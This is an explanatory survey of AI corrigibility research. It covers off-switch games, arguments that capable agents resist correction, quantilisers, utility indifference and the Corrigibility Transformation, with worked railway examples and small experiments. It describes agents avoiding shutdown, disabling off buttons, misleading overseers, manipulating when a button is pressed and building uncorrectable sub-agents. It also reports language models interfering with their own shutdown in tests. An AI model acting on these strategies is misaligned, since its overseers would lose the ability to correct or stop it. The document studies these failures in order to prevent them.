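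An overseer who reasons perfectly may still lack information. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the overseer's evidence gives it a 40% chance of being good. Allowing it would be worth −2 on average, so the overseer will stop it. If the robot has seen evidence that raises the chance to 90%, and can't share it, the robot expects 8 from acting and 0 from waiting for the overseer's decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such cases and finds that a robot may avoid shutdown even when the overseer is perfectly rational.

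*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an agent might not defer. The agent might not value learning, or it might be unsure that it would learn people's actual preferences.

### When the agent's model of people is wrong

Carey objects that the robot's uncertainty has to include the mistake its programmers made. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the robot calculates the −50 as +54. The faulty robot therefore expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, both more than the safe action. Nothing people tell it about which case it is in can change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down.

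Half of the faulty robots, or 5% of all robots, then lose 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No robot can gain more than 2, so the average is negative whatever instructions people give.

If the programmers build in a shutdown command that overrides the robot's own choice, people can order every robot to take the safe action and shut down any that disobey. The sound robots score 1 and the faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the command works, it will, and the losses return.

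Soares and colleagues raised a similar problem in 2015. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. It might ask whether people prefer opiates or stimulants, and still resist when they try to stop it from drugging them. The programmers' mistake was to make inner satisfaction the goal, and the agent is not uncertain about that.

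Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can check separately, so that it works even if they have made large mistakes elsewhere. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and a wrong utility function can create that incentive. The off-switch game still gives a good reason to build agents that are uncertain about people's goals, since they will accept corrections within the range of their uncertainty, but people most need a shutdown button for errors outside that range.

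### Does greater capability make an agent less corrigible?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked when he wrote *Corrigibility*, thinks these difficulties reflect a general conflict between intelligence and corrigibility. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, it argues that solving hard problems means finding plans that nobody anticipated and ways round obstacles, and that an agent that can do this will also find ways round a programmer's safeguard when it makes a goal harder to reach. MIRI therefore calls corrigibility "anti-natural".

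Developers could train an agent to make an exception for safeguards. MIRI expects the agent to learn something that only resembles corrigibility in training and differs from it in new situations, and it expects this difference to become more dangerous as the agent becomes more capable. MIRI concludes that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible will probably spoil one or both qualities.

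The opposing argument is that an agent can be good at getting round obstacles without trying to get round all of them. It might aim only to finish its present task by permitted means and not care what happens afterwards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow this, because they require an agent's preferences to be consistent but don't restrict what it values. An agent resists correction when it cares about distant results but not about how it brings them about.

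Thorstad adds that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes. Staying on may help with one goal and still be the wrong choice once the agent has weighed them all. If staying on would lead to a catastrophe, the catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

Some theorists have counted possible goals to try to show that resistance is likely. Thorstad reports that Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in training. Many of these functions assign different rewards in situations that never came up in training. In one such situation, an agent can shut down or choose among several options that keep it running. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping two rewards turns each function under which shutdown is best into one under which staying on is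 best. With enough options for staying on, this is the best choice under nearly all the functions.

Thorstad replies that trained systems don't choose at random among everything their training left open. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier work by Turner and colleagues, that knowing how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about how it will behave with the values it has.

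These replies weaken the claim that almost any capable agent will resist correction. They don't remove MIRI's worry about training, because a system can generalise well from garden snakes to albino snakes and still generalise badly from one way of evading shutdown to another. Thornley's result about patience is also relevant, because developers want agents that can carry out long projects, and such agents have to accept early losses for later gains. Still, a person can work patiently on a ten-year project and leave when dismissed. The two sides disagree mainly about whether training can reliably produce an agent that is patient in its work and still accepts shutdown, and the theorems don't settle this.

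In tests reported in 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with their own shutdown, though clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated this in most cases that Thorstad reviews. The behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model was protecting its goal, putting an instruction to finish its task ahead of an instruction to allow shutdown, or misunderstanding what people wanted. The effect of clearer instructions supports the last two explanations in those tests, but a model with a weak preference for staying on might also give way to a firm order. Varying what the model stands to lose would be more informative. An agent protecting a goal should give up more to avoid shutdown when shutdown would set that goal back further, and should stop resisting if someone else will complete the work equally well.

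## Limiting how hard an AI system works at a task

An agent that maximises its score has reason to mislead its programmers whenever doing so would raise that score even slightly, on balance. Designers might avoid this through *mild optimisation*, which means building an agent that looks for a good-enough result instead of the best one. Mild optimisation should also reduce the harm from a badly chosen goal, because an agent that searches less hard is less likely to find extreme plans that score well but that the designers would not want.

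### Settling for good enough

In the standard economic model, a rational person compares every option and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that people make such calculations in complex situations. He proposed a simpler procedure in which people divide results into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, then look for an option that can lead only to satisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. A later buyer might have paid $25,000, but the seller often has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Simon soon named this procedure *satisficing*.

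Satisficing saves a lot of work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking only for a line of play that led to a clearly won position, he could choose a move after examining fewer than 100.

Simon wanted to describe how people with limited time and knowledge make decisions. He noted that under his procedure there may be no satisfactory option, or several. If there are several, the threshold doesn't determine which one the agent picks. For example, the train-dispatching agent expected 850 punctual trains if it was honest and 870 if it sent misleading reports. A threshold of 840 would allow either plan, while a threshold of 860 would allow only the dishonest one.

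*Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes the same point with an agent that has to paint one car pink. Designers might give it a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds no utility if the first is pink. But an agent that maximises expected utility always has a reason to do more, because painting more cars or guarding the first one can raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, and then a little further.

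The designers could instead build a satisficer, an agent that may carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. It can stop after one car, but it doesn't have to, because the rule allows a plan with a 99.999999% chance too. The rule also allows plans in which the agent rewrites itself as a maximiser or builds one to do the job. Arbital adds that an agent makes many smaller choices while it thinks, and at each one, the highest-ranked option may be just as easy to take as any other good one. A satisficer may therefore behave like a maximiser even if nobody intended it to.

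### Drawing at random from the better plans

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule for how the agent picks among good plans. A *quantiliser* starts with a *base distribution*, a set of possible plans with a probability for each, such as the probability that a competent person would choose it. It ranks the plans by expected utility and draws one at random from the best fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. A 0.1-quantiliser draws from the best 10%. If *q* is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser that considers only plans a person might choose.

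If *D*(*a*) is the probability of plan *a* in the base distribution, the quantiliser picks that plan with probability at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Let *h*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* does and the score leaves out, and suppose this is never negative. Multiplying each plan's harm by its probability and adding up the results gives

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the base distribution.

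With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the agent imitated people.

For example, suppose human dispatchers would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 daily plans. Each plan's score is its number of punctual trains, and the scores are roughly normally distributed with a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 20. The plan with the highest score does harm that the score doesn't include, equivalent to losing 500 punctual trains.

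| How the agent picks a plan | Average score | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm | Score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 800 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 799.5 |
| From the best 10% | 835 | 1% | 5 | 830 |
| From the best 1% | 853 | 10% | 50 | 803 |
| The best plan | 865 | 100% | 500 | 365 |

Moving from imitation to a 0.1-quantiliser makes 35 more trains punctual and adds 4.5 units of harm. Reducing *q* tenfold again makes only 18 more trains punctual and adds 45 units of harm. Harm reaches its upper limit in every row because the harmful plan happens to have the top score. If that plan ranked 500th, neither quantiliser would pick it.

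Taylor also proved that this is the best possible guarantee of its kind. If people know only that the base distribution's expected harm is at most 0.5, all of that harm could come from a single plan that has a probability of 0.001 and does 500 units of harm. An agent that always picked that plan would do all 500, so the agent must not make any plan much more likely than it is in the base distribution. For a given limit on that increase, the agent scores highest by raising the probabilities of the best plans to the limit and dropping the rest, which is what a quantiliser does.

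A quantiliser is also less likely than a satisficer to hand its work to a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, explains that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise. If a human dispatcher has a one-in-a-million chance of building a maximiser, a 0.1-quantiliser has at most a one-in-100,000 chance, however well the maximiser would score.

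### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If the harmful plan in the table did 50,000 units of harm instead of 500, imitation would lose 50 units on average and the 0.1-quantiliser would lose 500, far more than it gains in punctual trains. *When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilising is best only if some fairly common actions clearly outperform imitation, and that people should otherwise use imitation.

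This also limits what a quantiliser can achieve. If a task needs a plan that a person would produce once in a million attempts, *q* has to be close to a millionth before the quantiliser is likely to pick that plan. The bound then allows about a million times the harm of the base distribution, so it offers very little protection.

Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. An agent that quantilises each of six decisions separately with *q* = 0.1 can choose a particular sequence of six actions up to a million times as often as a person would. Each action looks fairly ordinary, but together they may carry out a plan that a person would almost never follow. If the agent instead ranks plans for the whole day and draws once from the best tenth, it can choose any given plan at most ten times as often as a person would. But it then loses most of the improvement, because a person with a one-in-ten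 chance of making an excellent choice at each of six points will make all six only about once in a million days.

The score must also not leave out large benefits. Suppose one plan does 500 units of unscored harm and another, equally likely, brings 500 units of unscored benefit, so the base distribution looks harmless on average. If only the harmful plan scores well enough for the top tenth, the quantiliser can choose that plan but not the beneficial one. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the score can both overstate and understate a plan's value without limit, only imitation has any guarantee. If the score can understate the value without limit but overstate it only up to a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximising, not from a quantiliser in between.

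Carey then tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor stand-in for the real goal. In one, a car in a valley had to reach a finishing line quickly, but it was scored on how far to the right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards without falling, but it was scored on how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Agents that maximised the score did so in these ways and did badly at the real goals.

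The quantilisers beat the maximisers on all three tasks but did less well against plain imitation of human players. On the hopping task, the quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger values of *q* barely improved on it. In the valley and at pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator, even though the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. One likely reason is a shortage of examples. There were 3,835 recordings of people controlling the robot but only 380 of people playing pinball, so the best 1% of the pinball games is about four, too few to learn from.

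### Finding a base distribution

Quantilization depends on a base distribution that people can trust, and nobody knows how to write one down. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on human actions instead. Developers could train a language model on human writing, tell it that it is a good person with a certain task, have it generate many descriptions of what it would do, and then rank them.

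This makes a rough version easy to build. An agent can generate ten plans and take the one with the highest score. It then picks any plan at most ten times as often as the model would, which is the same limit as for a 0.1-quantiliser. In the train example, it averages about 831 punctual trains, compared with 835 for the quantiliser. But the model may sometimes produce a plan that no sensible person would choose, and ranking by score can make that plan more likely to be chosen. Using small values of *q* therefore requires a model that very rarely produces bad plans.

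Developers who fine-tune language models on human ratings often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. This resembles quantilising but doesn't impose the same limit. The usual penalty averages the logarithm of the change in probability over everything the model does, so it can stay small when one rare action becomes far more likely and the rest barely change. A model that chooses a one-in-a-million action 10% of the time has a smaller penalty than a 0.1-quantiliser, even though that action has become 100,000 times as likely. A contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, still calls how to train a real quantiliser an open problem.

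Even a perfect quantiliser limits harm without making its results correctable. If dispatchers usually write tight timetables and leave no notes, a quantiliser that learns from them will do the same, and the next planner will struggle to change the result. It also learns from them how willing to be to accept correction. If dispatchers hide a mistake from their managers on 1% of days, and hiding mistakes improves the score, a 0.1-quantiliser may hide them on up to 10% of days. Anyone who wants a corrigible quantiliser therefore needs examples from people who accept correction.

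### Restricting a planning system

An AI system's *corrigibility tax* is the performance that developers lose by making it corrigible. One thought experiment about this tax starts with a system that plans by searching through possible futures. The system has a list of available actions (such as everything a person can do in a web browser), a model that predicts the result of each action, and a function that scores the predicted situation. A fourth part narrows the search by picking the most promising actions at each step. With ten possible actions per step, there are a million sequences of six actions, but keeping only three per step leaves 729. The system can also carry out an action during the search to see what happens. It stops searching when it finds a situation that scores above a target.

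Each part of an AI system might be a language model of roughly human ability that is safe to use alone, but the combined system could be much more capable than any of its parts. The proposed restrictions come from a list of principles by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and each restriction removes some of the combined system's capability.

The scoring function could have upper and lower limits and score nearly every situation as either a pass or a fail, with many passing. The system then has nothing to gain from extreme results. The drawback is that people have to define success precisely in advance. They could ask for a flight to Rome under £200 next Tuesday, but not for the best holiday, because no holiday would clearly pass.

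Designers could also require the system to find several sufficiently different plans and choose one at random before acting. This is close to quantilising. The system gives up the advantage of the best plan over an average acceptable one, and it has to search for longer. It also has to plan without trying anything out, so errors in its predictions can build up over a long plan.

To keep its impact low, the system could measure how far a predicted future differs from the present and reject plans that exceed a limit. It could also predict what would happen if it stopped halfway, and reject plans that would leave a mess. These rules exclude any task that requires a large change. Choosing what to measure is also hard. If the system counted the things that change, it would be allowed to close one hospital but not to paint a thousand fences. The proposer admits that neither rule really captures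 low impact.

Another difficulty, according to Arbital, is that a system told to minimise its impact may try as hard as it can to do so. It would then put as much pressure on the impact measure as a maximiser puts on its score, and would probably find any flaw in the measure. A fixed limit is safer because the system can stop once its impact is below that limit.

Finally, the system could ask its operators for advice as one of its available actions, and people could check a random sample of its scores. For a million predicted situations, checking one in a thousand at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. Some further restrictions have even greater drawbacks. A rule against modelling other minds in detail would make it harder for the system to manipulate people, but it might rule out the most capable language models.

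The proposer concludes that corrigibility may be easy to add to such a system but will make it much less capable. This conclusion is based on the design alone, since nobody has run the system with and without each restriction on the same tasks. The loss of capability would surely vary by task. A search for a cheap flight already has a clear pass mark and little impact, so the restrictions would barely affect it, but they might make it impossible for the system to run a railway for a year.

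The proposal also leaves out some of what corrigibility requires. It doesn't specify how people would shut the system down, so it doesn't show how much an off switch would add to the tax. And it assumes that none of the system's parts has its own aims. The restrictions would probably fail if the language model that chooses actions were secretly trying to escape them. Still, a large tax may be acceptable. The proposer suspects that a system only slightly better than people would be enough for most of what people want from AI, in which case developers could start with a more capable system and give up the extra capability.

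### Good tools can work very well

All of these methods assume that an agent is safer if it does its task less well. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell disagree. They think a system is corrigible to the extent that people can usefully treat it as a tool, like a screwdriver.

Wentworth and Lorell begin with how people plan. Someone who decides to hang pictures in a flat can leave open how to fix them to the wall, expecting to work that out later without changing the rest of the plan. A tool is something that solves many problems of this kind. To be useful in many plans, it must not interfere with the parts it wasn't meant to touch, which they call respecting modularity. A screwdriver that shoots flames from its handle can turn screws, but nobody can use it in a wooden house.

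People also need to see what a tool is doing and adjust it as they go. If a drill gives no sign that a screw has become tight, its user will strip the thread or crack the wood. Wentworth and Lorell think nearly every practical problem requires this, though they don't treat it as part of the definition of a tool.

On this view, solving a subproblem extremely well is fine unless the search for a better solution causes side effects or makes the work harder to see and correct. For example, a chess program may play far better than any person, but its moves affect only the board. The user can close it at any time, and making it play worse would not make it easier to close.

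The two approaches give up different things. Suppose a planner can save 10 minutes on one train's journey by using a free track, or 12 minutes by taking a platform that another train needs. A planning tool that avoids side effects gives up the extra 2 minutes. A system that chooses at random among acceptable plans may give up much more, and may still choose the plan that takes the other train's platform. But many optimised solutions get much of their performance from side effects and shared parts. In a railway where every platform is busy, almost any faster journey takes something from another train, so a tool that isn't allowed to do this can hardly improve the timetable.

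Wentworth and Lorell's view also leaves more work to people, who have to decide what they want and divide the problem into parts that a tool can solve. Wentworth and Lorell argue that nobody can simply ask a corrigible system to solve AI alignment, since a tool can't do a task that its user is confused about. A comparison of capability on well-defined tasks would not measure this extra work.

Wentworth and Lorell's account isn't yet precise enough to build into a system. Whether an effect counts as a side effect depends on how people divide up their plans. A drill's noise, for example, matters in a hospital but not on a building site. Wentworth and Lorell expect different people to divide problems in similar ways. They hope researchers can describe this pattern mathematically, but regard that as an open problem. They also leave open whether visibility, ease of correction and a lack of side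 effects are enough to make something corrigible.

### Goals that serve other goals

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell suggested a possible source for the constraints on a good tool. They distinguished *terminal* goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from *instrumental* goals, which it pursues only because they help with something else.

Suppose someone's only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. They don't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But first they need cocoa powder, so getting it is an instrumental goal. If they smash the eggs while rushing to the shop, they will have the cocoa but won't be able to make the cake. Getting the cocoa therefore comes with unstated constraints against ruining anything else the cake needs.

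The constraints are broader in a restaurant. Suppose a chef cares only about the restaurant's long-term success, so baking a cake that a customer orders is an instrumental goal. Nobody knows what customers will order tomorrow, so the chef should avoid wasting ingredients or damaging tools that might be useful. Other chefs are also at work, so the chef should put the remaining eggs back where they will look for them, or tell them where the eggs are. Pursuing an instrumental goal in a shared kitchen therefore requires the chef to be predictable and to let others see what they are doing, which people also want from a corrigible AI system.

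A chef who bakes a cake for the restaurant's sake has a reason to leave clean plates, counter space and money for the other staff, and even to wipe down a counter if they are busier. A chef whose terminal goal was one cake might seize these resources instead, because they are useful for almost any goal in the restaurant. Theorists often expect a capable agent to seize resources for the same reason.

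Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an agent needs a terminal goal. If many different aims produce nearly the same constraints, designers could build an agent that has only instrumental goals. It would avoid getting in the way of almost anyone's plans, including a plan to correct it. It would also keep other agents informed about its actions, which an agent designed only for low impact might not do. They suggest looking for a mathematical description of these constraints, and training systems to work alongside many others on shared goals to see whether the constraints appear. So far this is a research plan with no experimental results to support it.

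### Whose subgoals the constraints protect

Max Harms, a researcher who has proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal, replied that the restaurant example relies on the chefs all working for the same restaurant. Two agents with the same final goal will want to coordinate and keep each other informed, but the example gives a chef no reason to do this for anyone else. Wentworth and Lorell had acknowledged that the chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. Harms considers this the central problem. An agent easily learns to control its own limbs so that it can redirect them, but people need to build an AI system that they can redirect like a limb, even when it is much more capable than they are.

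Harms expected an agent with no terminal goal to be fairly easy to make. He predicted that it would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything. He saw no reason why such an agent would let people spend any money it had.

The defence is that the constraints would forbid this, because turning a city into batteries interferes with nearly every plan that anyone in it might have. An agent could still build many batteries, but it would have to leave other plans intact and make the batteries available to others.

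Harms accepted that this was a different idea from the one he had criticised, and described two ways to prevent a subgoal from harming the wider plan. An agent can check each action against its final goal, or it can follow general constraints, such as making only local and reversible changes. An agent without a final goal can rely only on the constraints.

Harms also worries that constraints are usually either too easy to get around or too strict to work under. A chef who may never do anything irreversible can't crack an egg, but if the rule allows small irreversible changes, the chef can make a thousand of them. Harms doesn't see how to write a rule that permits all ordinary work and still stops an agent from finding ways around it. He would rather have an agent that knows roughly how reversible its actions usually are and stops to ask a person when one looks unusual. Such an agent needs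 a particular person to ask, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's proposed constraints don't depend on anyone in particular.

Another proposal replaces fixed constraints with prices inside the system. The system charges each subgoal for what it uses, including floor space, robot time and the right to make noise. Suppose the restaurant has 12 eggs, and an omelette uses two eggs and earns 8. Eggs are then worth 4 each. The chef shouldn't bake a six-egg cake that earns 20, because its eggs cost 24, but should bake a four-egg cake that earns 18, because its eggs cost 16. The chef can work this out without knowing who wants the omelettes, and the rule limits waste without forbidding anyone to use an egg.

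Economists have shown that suitable prices exist for a wide range of allocation problems, but only under certain assumptions. For example, one person's demand for a good must not depend on whether others have it, which rules out goods such as telephones. Harms thinks the proposal is mostly right, but expects that calculating some prices would take more effort than the problem is worth. People respond to an AI system's actions in complicated ways, so the system may be unable to put a price on damage to its reputation. The system might do better to be cautious by default and consider exceptions one by one.

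Prices don't answer his first objection either. The eggs are worth 4 each because the restaurant wants the money from omelettes. A taxi driver's time has no price in this system unless the restaurant has a use for it, so an AI system's internal prices protect people only to the extent that its goals already include their interests.

### When a means becomes an end

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questions whether terminal and instrumental goals are different kinds of thing. He compares goals to genes. Plants depend so heavily on the genes for chlorophyll that these genes hardly ever change. Someone could call them terminal genes and predict that all the others will evolve to help pass them on. The prediction would be fairly accurate, but evolution doesn't aim to preserve chlorophyll. The genes for it came early, later genes came to depend on them, and changing them would break too much. Wimsatt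 called this process generative entrenchment.

Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. People start with a few early values and find strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become fixed and produce further strategies, until people pursue some of them for their own sake. If an AI system's goals develop like this, Wentworth and Lorell can't rely on its instrumental goals staying instrumental. For example, a chef who saves money so that the restaurant can buy ingredients may end up refusing to spend it.

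Ngo sees this as how rich and complex values grow out of simple ones, so he doesn't regard it as simply a fault. He also thinks that different goals can often gain from cooperation. A critic compared the process to a small research charity that starts to seek profit and political influence as it grows into a huge company. The critic argued that if the charity's founders could press a button to prevent that, they should.

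Another objection to Ngo suggests a way to tell the two kinds of goal apart. Instrumental goals depend on beliefs. Someone who eats spinach only because it is healthy will stop if they learn that it isn't, while someone who likes the taste will carry on. If an AI system's goal is still instrumental, people can correct it by giving the system better information, without changing its values. To test this with the chef who saves money, developers could show the chef that a supplier will now deliver any ingredient on credit. If the chef then spends the savings, saving was still a means of serving the restaurant. If the chef believes the new information but keeps the savings, saving has probably become an end in itself.

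## Goals that make an agent accept correction, and what they cost

Quantilisers and limits on search restrict how an agent pursues its goal. Other proposals change the goal itself so that the agent gains nothing by resisting correction and can still pursue its task without those restrictions.

### Compensating the agent

An agent that gets a fixed reward for being shut down will avoid shutdown if the reward is too small and get people to shut it down if the reward is too large. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a reward that adjusts to equal the utility the agent would lose by being corrected. He called this *utility indifference*.

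*Indifference utility functions*, a short note by Armstrong, gives a formula for a button that changes an agent's goal from *u* to *v*. The agent normally scores *u*. If people press the button and the change goes through, it scores *v* + *C*, where

*C* = E(*u* | pressed, change fails) − E(*v* | pressed, change succeeds),

and E means the expected value in the case described. The button has to fail very occasionally, so that the first case is possible.

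Suppose the agent that counts punctual trains expects a score of 900 if its programmers press the button and the change fails, and 500 on the new goal if the change succeeds. *C* is then 400, so the agent expects 900 either way. Misleading reports that delay 20 trains would only lower its score.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires that the agent want to keep the switch working, even if the agent can modify itself. Compensation gives the agent no reason to preserve the switch.

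The result also depends on when the agent's compensation is calculated. Carey considered a naive version that sets it to the value the agent would expect from continuing once it has reached the button. If that value is 95, the agent avoids the button when another route is worth 96, but lets people shut it down when the detour reduces that route's value to 94.

Soares and colleagues examined a version in which, if the button is pressed, the agent gets the score it would expect if nobody pressed it. Suppose the agent scores one point for each train that runs on time, and there is an even chance of a storm tomorrow. The railway runs 900 trains on time in clear weather and 600 in a storm, so the agent expects to score 750. If it arranges for people to press the button whenever there is a storm, every day without a press is clear, and the expected score without a press rises to 900. The agent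 then gets 900 on stormy days too, although no more trains run on time. Theorists call this *managing the news*.

One repair is to rank plans by how well they would do if something outside the agent's control stopped every press from taking effect. The storm then counts equally whatever people do with the button, so the agent expects 750 and has no reason to arrange a press. But it plans as though nobody will ever shut it down. According to *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a forum post that reinvented this design, the agent ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off only when it sees someone press it. If people leave the button on the floor, the agent won't avoid stepping on it. The post's author later added that the agent makes bad side bets about the button. For example, it would accept a bet that gains one punctual train if nobody presses the button and loses 500 if somebody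 does, even when a press is likely.

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown also ignores the chance of it when planning ordinary work. Suppose that under one plan, 900 trains run on time if the agent works all day, but only 400 do if people shut it down at noon, because nobody else knows where the trains should go. Under a second plan, which includes written orders for a human dispatcher, 890 trains run on time on a full day and 800 after a noon shutdown. If the chance of a shutdown is 10%, the first plan averages 850 and the second 881. The indifferent agent chooses the first plan however likely the shutdown is.

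The agent may also build other agents that don't shut down when the button is pressed. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list conditions under which utility indifference benefits the user. People must notice when they should stop the agent. However the agent behaved earlier, they must still be able to stop it and any agents it has built. The agent must give every possible instruction some probability, and the precautions that make shutdown harmless must not lower its utility. Utility indifference doesn't itself ensure that people can still stop the agents, and Carey and Everitt give an example in which the agent ends up ignoring instructions.

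### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to turn nearly any goal into one that makes an agent accept updates. An *update* is a change to the agent's goal, and shutdown counts as one. The method covers only updates that people send through channels they designated in advance.

Designers first let the agent refuse any update without penalty. An agent that can do this has no reason to hide the update button or deceive anyone. All its resistance then takes the form of refusal, which designers can choose whether to reward.

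They next ask, for each action, how well the agent would do on its original goal if it took that action, refused any update, and carried on with the original goal. This prediction becomes the reward for the action, whether or not the agent really refuses. Finally, the agent gets a small bonus δ for accepting updates. If *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) is the predicted long-run score for action *a* in situation *s*, the reward is

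*R*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates,

and the same without δ if it refuses.

In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request in order to reach a target. It can go straight to the target or first press a button that disables the tile. Suppose reaching the target is worth 100 if the agent goes straight there and 95 if it presses the button first, the tile triggers a request half the time, and δ is 1.

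| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes directly, refuses shutdown | 100 | 100 |
| Goes directly, accepts shutdown | 50 | 101 |
| Disables the tile, refuses shutdown | 95 | 95 |
| Disables the tile, accepts shutdown | 95 | 96 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by going directly and refusing. If designers simply ban refusal, it does best by disabling the tile. Under the transformed goal, the agent goes directly and accepts. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it doesn't try to provoke one.

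### Why the agent must be myopic

A *myopic* agent chooses each action only for the reward that action brings. If the transformed agent also took later rewards into account, it would again have a reason to resist shutdown, because it would lose all of those rewards.

Myopia usually makes an agent bad at long tasks. Hudson avoids this by making the immediate reward a prediction of the long-run score. If the prediction is good, a dispatcher that holds a train now to prevent ten delays later gets the credit immediately.

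Common training methods already work partly like this. In an *actor-critic* system, one part of a network (the actor) picks actions, and another (the critic) predicts the total reward that will follow. Hudson explains in the forum post *Defining corrigible and useful goals* that choosing the action with the highest predicted total is not enough to make an agent corrigible, because the prediction falls whenever an action makes shutdown more likely. The transformation has the critic predict the total as if the agent will refuse shutdown.

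The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the reward is already fixed by the time the agent could alter its own goal or beliefs. Hudson proves that the transformed goal therefore gives the agent no incentive to make such changes deliberately. Utility indifference lacks this protection, because an agent whose reward depends on its own expectations can increase that reward by becoming more optimistic.

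The basic method does not stop the agent from building other agents that refuse correction. An extended version also lets the agent refuse updates to the agents it creates, so that it loses nothing by making them correctable. It then adds a large penalty for creating any that aren't. The penalty requires a list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests starting with any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal, but doubts that anyone can fully define what counts as creating an agent.

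### What "without sacrificing performance" means

Hudson claims that the transformation works "without sacrificing performance". The supporting theorem compares two ideal agents, one with the original goal and one with the transformed goal, that can both refuse updates without penalty. Measured by the original goal, their expected scores are equal up to the first update request, when the comparison stops. The theorem also assumes that the world responds to both agents in the same way, but Hudson expects people to cooperate more with a corrigible agent, which would favour the transformed goal.

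The transformed agent may even do better than an ordinary agent that has to use resources to refuse updates, since it uses none to prevent them. If the designers set the wrong goal, it is reasonable to stop the comparison at the first correction request, because they no longer want a high score on that goal. But the theorem doesn't count the losses from corrections that are themselves mistakes.

The transformed agent ranks actions as though it will refuse every update, so it ignores the harm of being unprepared for one and also chooses the plan without written orders. This follows from Hudson's definition of corrigibility, under which guaranteeing that updates won't take effect must never change which actions are best. An agent that writes orders only because it may be shut down at noon would stop writing them under that guarantee, so it doesn't count as corrigible. Hudson also proves that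 no corrigible goal can outperform the transformed one, but that proof too measures performance as if updates never took effect.

The agent may still disable its off switch by accident. If dismantling the button frees a part that makes one more train punctual, the transformed agent dismantles it, because it predicts outcomes on the assumption that it would refuse shutdown anyway. If disabling the button neither helps nor hinders punctuality, the agent has no preference. Hudson therefore advises designing the channels so that disrupting them would set back the agent's goal at least slightly, and suggests adding separate incentives for cautious behaviour.

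The theorem also does not address what it takes to train such an agent. In the forum post, Hudson says that training may need more computation and data because the critic has to learn what happens after a refusal, which requires the agent to refuse some updates during training. Hudson conjectures that the share of refusals could fall towards zero, and suggests saving refused updates for the next time the agent accepts one.

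### Tests in small worlds and on language models

Hudson's first experiment used a grid with two shutdown tiles, each triggering 90% of the time. Only one belonged to a designated channel, and the agent was meant to accept shutdown from that tile and disable the other. Hudson trained five kinds of agent, with 64 training runs for each. The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles were active, about as often as the tile triggered. None of the other kinds did so in more than 10% of runs. Agents that could not refuse pressed the button that disabled the designated tile in 63% of runs, as the theory predicts.

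In the second experiment, an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that replaced its policy with one of picking only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, transformed agents accepted the update 98% of the time and standard agents 5%. Agents that could not refuse avoided the supervised fruit, averaging 0.3 pieces compared with 7.8 for standard agents. Their harvest of ripe fruit was also a third smaller. A large reward for accepting updates worked as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but where fruit was scarce it led to 74% acceptance, compared with 95% for the transformation.

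The performance claim excludes the fruit lost once an update replaces the agent. When fruit was plentiful, a standard agent picked about 24 pieces in 32 steps. A transformed agent picked about 2.4 before the update replaced it, typically after two steps. This counts as success because the designers wanted the old behaviour to stop, but an update sent by mistake would have reduced the harvest by the same amount.

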